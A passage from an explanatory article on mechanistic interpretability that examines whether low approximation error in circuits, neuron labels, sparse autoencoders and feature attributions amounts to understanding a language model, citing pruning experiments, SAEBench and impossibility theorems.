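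One circuit chooses between "he" and "she" after a sentence about a named person. In the full model, an attention head attends mainly to the name. In the circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. The answer is still right because the circuit keeps only nodes that respond to names. A researcher who studied the circuit alone would miss how the full model finds the name.

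Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. The full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss on the original prompts, but many of these produced a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender names.

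Pruning could even create nonsensical behaviour. When the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Pruning was optimised for correct answers to the task, not agreement with the full model, so the nonsense circuit would have a large error if measured against the full model's outputs. Still, the result shows that a search can reach high accuracy on a nonsense task just by choosing what to remove.

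An explanation can have low error but describe the wrong mechanism if, for example, the effects of the components it leaves out cancel. Suppose M, the plural verb's lead, is 3.0, and four neurons outside a circuit add 1.5, 0.5, −1.2 and −0.8 to it. These contributions sum to zero, so ablating all four neurons leaves M at 3.0 and the circuit looks perfectly faithful. But each neuron affects M, and ablating only the first two would lower it to 1.0. A large model has a huge number of possible subsets of neurons, so an optimiser may find one whose effects cancel and make the error low.

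Ablating random subsets of the excluded neurons would expose this cancellation, because the effects of most subsets wouldn't cancel. A stricter test is to search for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. The search could also make a good circuit fail by exploiting noise in individual prompts, so some researchers require the same subset to be used for a whole batch of prompts.

Normalisation also lets pruning reach a low loss with the wrong mechanism. It scales up what is left after ablation, so a few nodes that add only a little to the correct answer can dominate the output. Fixing the scaling factors at their values in the full model made the circuits much larger for the same loss. The resulting circuits worked better on same-gender names in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scale doesn't reliably give a faithful circuit.

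### Does the mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Some researchers care about an unfaithful explanation only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation may not need to be the only valid one if it lets people predict and control a model. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

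Others object that an explanation could match a model's outputs on every possible input and still describe the wrong mechanism. One program could multiply by repeated addition and another by the long multiplication taught in school. Both would always give the same product, so no test of their outputs could show which method a model had learned. A researcher who wants to know whether a model works out an answer or recalls it is asking about the intermediate steps.

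The two views are closer in practice than they sound if predictions include the results of interventions. A researcher could tell the multiplication programs apart by changing an intermediate sum. The memorising transcoder predicts the wrong outputs near the repeated input, and the lookup table predicts the wrong result when the XOR values disappear. So even a researcher who cares only about predictions has reason to distrust a low error on a narrow set of prompts.

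The XOR network is a harder case because two formulas passed the same causal test. Some of its neurons may carry the intermediate values for one formula while others carry those for the second. If so, there may be no single answer to which formula the network uses.

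## Does a low error mean that people understand the model?

A low approximation error shows that a method has estimated the components' effects accurately, which is only part of understanding the model. A researcher could know the exact effect of every neuron on the choice between "are" and "is" without knowing what any of them responds to, or which verb the model would choose in a new sentence. Understanding in this fuller sense takes three things:

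- a correct ranking, which identifies the components that matter, such as a neuron whose patch lowers the plural verb's lead by 1.2
- correct labels, which describe what those components do, such as responding to plural nouns
- correct predictions of what the model will do in new cases, such as choosing "is" after "The secretary near the cars"

Approximation error bears only on the ranking and the effect sizes behind it.

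### An exact effect with the wrong label

A component can affect the output without carrying any information about the task. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of a grammatical number signal, which is 1.0 for a plural noun, and unrelated noise. Neuron B carries only the noise, and later layers compute M = A − B, so the noise cancels. If the noise is 0.4, then A is 1.4, B is 0.4 and M is 1.0. Patching B to 0.1, its value on another prompt, raises M to 1.3. Because M is a linear function of A and B, attribution patching estimates this effect of 0.3 with no error. But B's activation doesn't indicate whether the noun is plural, so anyone who labelled B a plural neuron because of its effect would be wrong.

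*Explainable AI needs formalization* uses the term "suppressor variables" for inputs like B, which have no statistical association with the target. Several attribution methods, including gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, give them importance. This is correct for someone who wants to know how the model works, because M does depend on B, but it would be a mistake to conclude that B is associated with the target.

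Labels are also harder to check than effects, because there is no equivalent of activation patching to give the right label. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues consider it impractical to create correct labels for neurons, so they score each method by how well it agrees with the others, which can't reveal a mistake that the methods share.

### Testing written explanations of neurons

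Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the texts on which it is most active and describing what those texts have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations and correlating the predictions with the real activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8, a score that only the top 0.6% of neurons reached. For each explanation, they collected sentences containing words that fitted it and sentences that activated the neuron.

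Neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Among these explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy, so it could not be used to pick out the more accurate ones.

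Huang and colleagues show how a poor explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

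Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way the explanations suggest. For example, if a group of neurons represents the year, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2001 when those neurons are set to their values from "The year after 2000 is". The tests covered numbers, verbs, times and places, and used groups of neurons because a concept may be spread over many of them.

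On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Number neurons did better than random, but much worse than neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. So the layers contained the information, but the explanations were a poor guide to where it was.

These results are for an old model and an early method of writing explanations, so the error rates may not apply to newer ones. But a better explainer might still use vague wording. One explanation was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. Over 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium.

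### The cost of replacing features with words

A stricter test is to run the model using only what the explanations contain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this for one layer of Pythia-160M:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to replace the layer's MLP, with 32 features active at a time.
2. They used a language model to write a one-sentence explanation of each feature.
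3. They gave Llama 3 8B each explanation and a piece of text, and had it predict from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
4. They rescaled the predictions to match the usual distribution of the feature's activations, kept the 32 largest and ran the rest of the model with them.

To help interpret the resulting losses, they compared them with those of earlier versions of Pythia that had seen only part of the training data.

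| Version of the layer | Training data giving a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Original MLP | 100% |
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
| MLP output set to zero | About the same as with predicted activations |

The percentages are rough, because the loss on these prompts didn't fall steadily during training. Even so, replacing the features with their explanations removed nearly all of the layer's remaining value. The result was similar for an SAE on the residual stream.

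The main problem was false positives. Even if Llama had correctly classified 99% of the inactive features, it would have marked more than 300 of them as active per token, about ten times the number that are active. It correctly classified only 80%, which corresponds to roughly 6,500 false positives per token. Rescaling removed many of these, but also many features that should have been active. An explanation therefore has to specify both when a feature is active and when it is inactive, and a short description of the feature's strongest examples rarely specifies the latter.

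When Paulo and Belrose calibrated the predictions to the actual distribution of activations instead of an estimate of it, the rewritten model did better than one with the layer set to zero. Using a more capable model than Llama 3 8B as the reader might also help.

This test is stricter than most researchers need. A researcher explaining subject-verb agreement doesn't have to predict 32,768 features on arbitrary text. But the test shows how much information a plausible label can leave out.

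### Accurate labels for a model that has learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without showing anything the model has learned, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* suggests by comparing trained and random Pythia models. Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they showed a language model texts with certain tokens marked and asked it which markings fitted the feature.

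In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only for a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

This is probably because a random network still preserves information about which token it received. Many of its SAE features were active on only one token or a few, and a description such as "active on the word 'parents'" is easy to write and verify. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the score doesn't reflect this. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with those for random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

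### From 257 neurons to an account of one answer

Arora and colleagues show what it takes to turn an attribution ranking into an explanation people can use. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to trace, in a different model, the steps in such an answer, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in neurons.

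RelP gave 257 neurons with high attribution scores. At this point the researchers had a list of numbers, which didn't show whether the model had worked out the state or simply associated Dallas with Austin. They read automatically generated descriptions of the neurons, picked out 23 with particularly meaningful ones, and sorted these into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
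| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The neurons' descriptions alone wouldn't always have been enough to group them. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group has the description "words ending in 'un'". The groups make sense only to someone who already has the question and the likely steps in mind.

Arora and colleagues then tested the groups by steering, which means multiplying the neurons' activations by a fixed number. Suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capital of another state. This result is more specific than a fall in the score for "Austin", because it suggests that the model lost the information about which state was meant but kept the information that the answer should be a capital. Steering changed the top answer in the expected way for every group except "state".

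They also steered one "say a capital" neuron across all 50 questions. This usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, but their test was harder because the model had to give the specific answer from another prompt.

The study supports the two-step account, but Arora and colleagues knew what to look for when they labelled the neurons, because the six groups came from the earlier study. The account doesn't cover the other 234 neurons. They also chose a steering strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times the normal activation. A large multiple can put the model in a state it never normally enters, which makes the result weaker evidence of what the neurons usually do. In a follow-up, they present ADAG, a system that automates much of the grouping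 and description.

### Does better reconstruction make features more useful?

Researchers often treat the reconstruction error of learned features as a proxy for how useful the features will be. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most developers try to lower the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. In theory, an SAE with unlimited features could reach zero error with only one feature active at a time by having a separate feature for every possible activation vector, but those features would explain nothing.

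The trained SAEs showed the same result less strongly. Matryoshka SAEs (unrelated to Matryoshka attribution) learn broad and narrow features together so that a broad concept doesn't split into many small ones. With fewer than 100 active features, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, they ranked first on five of the benchmark's eight measures.

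One of those measures is feature absorption, which affects labels. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them but not on the rest, because a more specific feature is active on those instead. The label "starts with S" would then be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. In most SAE designs, increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores but worsened absorption. The features of these larger SAEs were thus easier to describe but less likely to be active on everything that fit the description.

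Another measure, spurious correlation removal, is closer to a practical task. It starts with a classifier that should recognise professions but has also learned to use gender. Researchers set the SAE features most associated with gender to zero and measure how much the classifier improves. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical SAEs such as Matryoshka beat the others by 30% to 40% on this measure and on absorption. The advantage in correlation removal didn't appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

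David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers shouldn't use two of its related measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, to evaluate SAEs. With 500 features set to zero, the scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would make an untrained SAE better than a trained one. Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, which Chanin didn't audit, and on RAVEL, which tests whether a researcher can change one fact about a city without changing others. One part of RAVEL was among the more reliable measures in his tests.

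Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four SAEs, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. Researchers can therefore measure error more precisely than usefulness, but error doesn't reliably predict usefulness. If SAEBench shows no practical benefit from a small reduction in error, there may be none, or it may be too small for the benchmark to detect.

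### Exact attributions and new inputs

Even exact attributions can leave a person unable to predict what the model will do next. Take two functions of one input x:

F(x) = x

G(x) = 3x − 2x²

F and G are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases, and patching x from 1 to 0 has a measured effect of −1 in both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises F to 1.1 and lowers G to 0.88. Someone who knew only the attributions, even with no error, could not tell whether this change would raise or lower the output.

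*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, gives a general version of this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for attribution methods that satisfy both conservation and linearity, using the attributions to infer the model's behaviour can be no better than random guessing. Linearity means that the attributions for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

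In the example, the difference between G and F is h(x) = 2x − 2x², which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so its attribution is 0 by conservation. By linearity, adding h to any function of x leaves the attribution unchanged. But it lowers the slope at x = 1 by 2, which can reverse the effect of a small change in x.

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich. If the model had to be a straight line, only F would fit both points, and the attribution would be enough to predict the rest. Neural networks easily satisfy the assumption. The plain gradient doesn't have the conservation property, so this result doesn't apply to it. Its value at x = 1 is 1 for F and −1 for G, which correctly predicts the effect of a small change, though not of a large one.

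The theorem is about what can happen, and a trained language model may be much better behaved than G. The theorem also concerns attributions to inputs, although the same arithmetic applies to a neuron whose activation goes from 0 to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what the attributions are for. Running the model several times on suitable inputs can then work better than a complex attribution method. In the example, one run at x = 1.1 would answer the question.

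Strongly correlated features also make predictions about a retrained model harder. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers this case, in which equally good models can rely on different features. If one model relies more on feature A and another more on feature B, no single ranking of the two features can be faithful to both models. A ranking that is exact for one model may therefore be a poor guide to a retrained one, even if the two models behave almost identically.

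### Testing whether people can predict the model

Bilodeau and colleagues' results don't involve human participants. A language model made the predictions in the studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Heap and colleagues, and in SAEBench's automated interpretability scoring. In the state-capital study, the researchers judged the steering results against their own expectations. None of this work directly measures whether an attribution or a label helps other people predict a model.

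To test understanding directly, researchers could show three groups of people the same prompts and the model's answers. The second group would also see the attribution ranking, and the third would see both the ranking and the labels. All three groups would then predict the model's answers to new prompts. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would show how much the ranking improved their predictions, and the difference between the last two would show how much the labels added.

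If the model picks the right verb 95% of the time, anyone who knows English can predict its choice 95% of the time without any explanation. So the new prompts would have to include many on which the model makes mistakes, or on which two plausible explanations lead to different answers. Researchers could also ask participants to predict what happens when a group of neurons is suppressed, since knowing English helps little with that.

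### How much should error count?

Some researchers treat low error as a minimum requirement, though nobody has established how low it needs to be. Karvonen and colleagues describe good reconstruction at a given sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient", and Heap and colleagues call the common SAE metrics useful but insufficient. The requirement seems reasonable for very large errors, because features that miss most of an activation can't explain what the model does with it. It is less helpful for choosing between two fairly accurate explanations. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, had somewhat larger errors than several other designs but did better on most of the other measures.

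Another view is that people can learn more from a simpler account with a larger error. Researchers act on this view more often than they argue for it. Arora and colleagues based their account of the Dallas question on 23 of 257 neurons and described it in only two steps. Ameisen and colleagues give up some accuracy when they prune their attribution graphs to a readable size. In the agreement example, a circuit of 200 neurons can reproduce M almost exactly, while the rule "the verb agrees with the subject" doesn't give a value for M. But a person can use the rule to predict the verb after "The secretary near the cars", which would be very hard to do from a list of 200 neurons.

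A simple rule can be easy to remember but wrong, as the nearest-noun rule would be if the model uses the subject. Accepting a larger error for the sake of simplicity is justified only if the simpler account also makes correct predictions on prompts where competing accounts fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues would judge methods by their success at a specific task. Karvonen and colleagues partly agree, since they want to evaluate SAEs on properties that matter to their users. Judging methods by task success avoids having to define understanding, but people can succeed at a task without understanding much. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the tasks in SAEBench, and someone who only wants to remove gender bias from a classifier should probably use whichever method works best.

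Tasks also need known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled concepts cover only a small part of what a language model represents. A researcher looking for behaviour that nobody has thought to test has no labelled examples of it. An account in words would be most valuable in this kind of search, but its value is also hardest to measure there.
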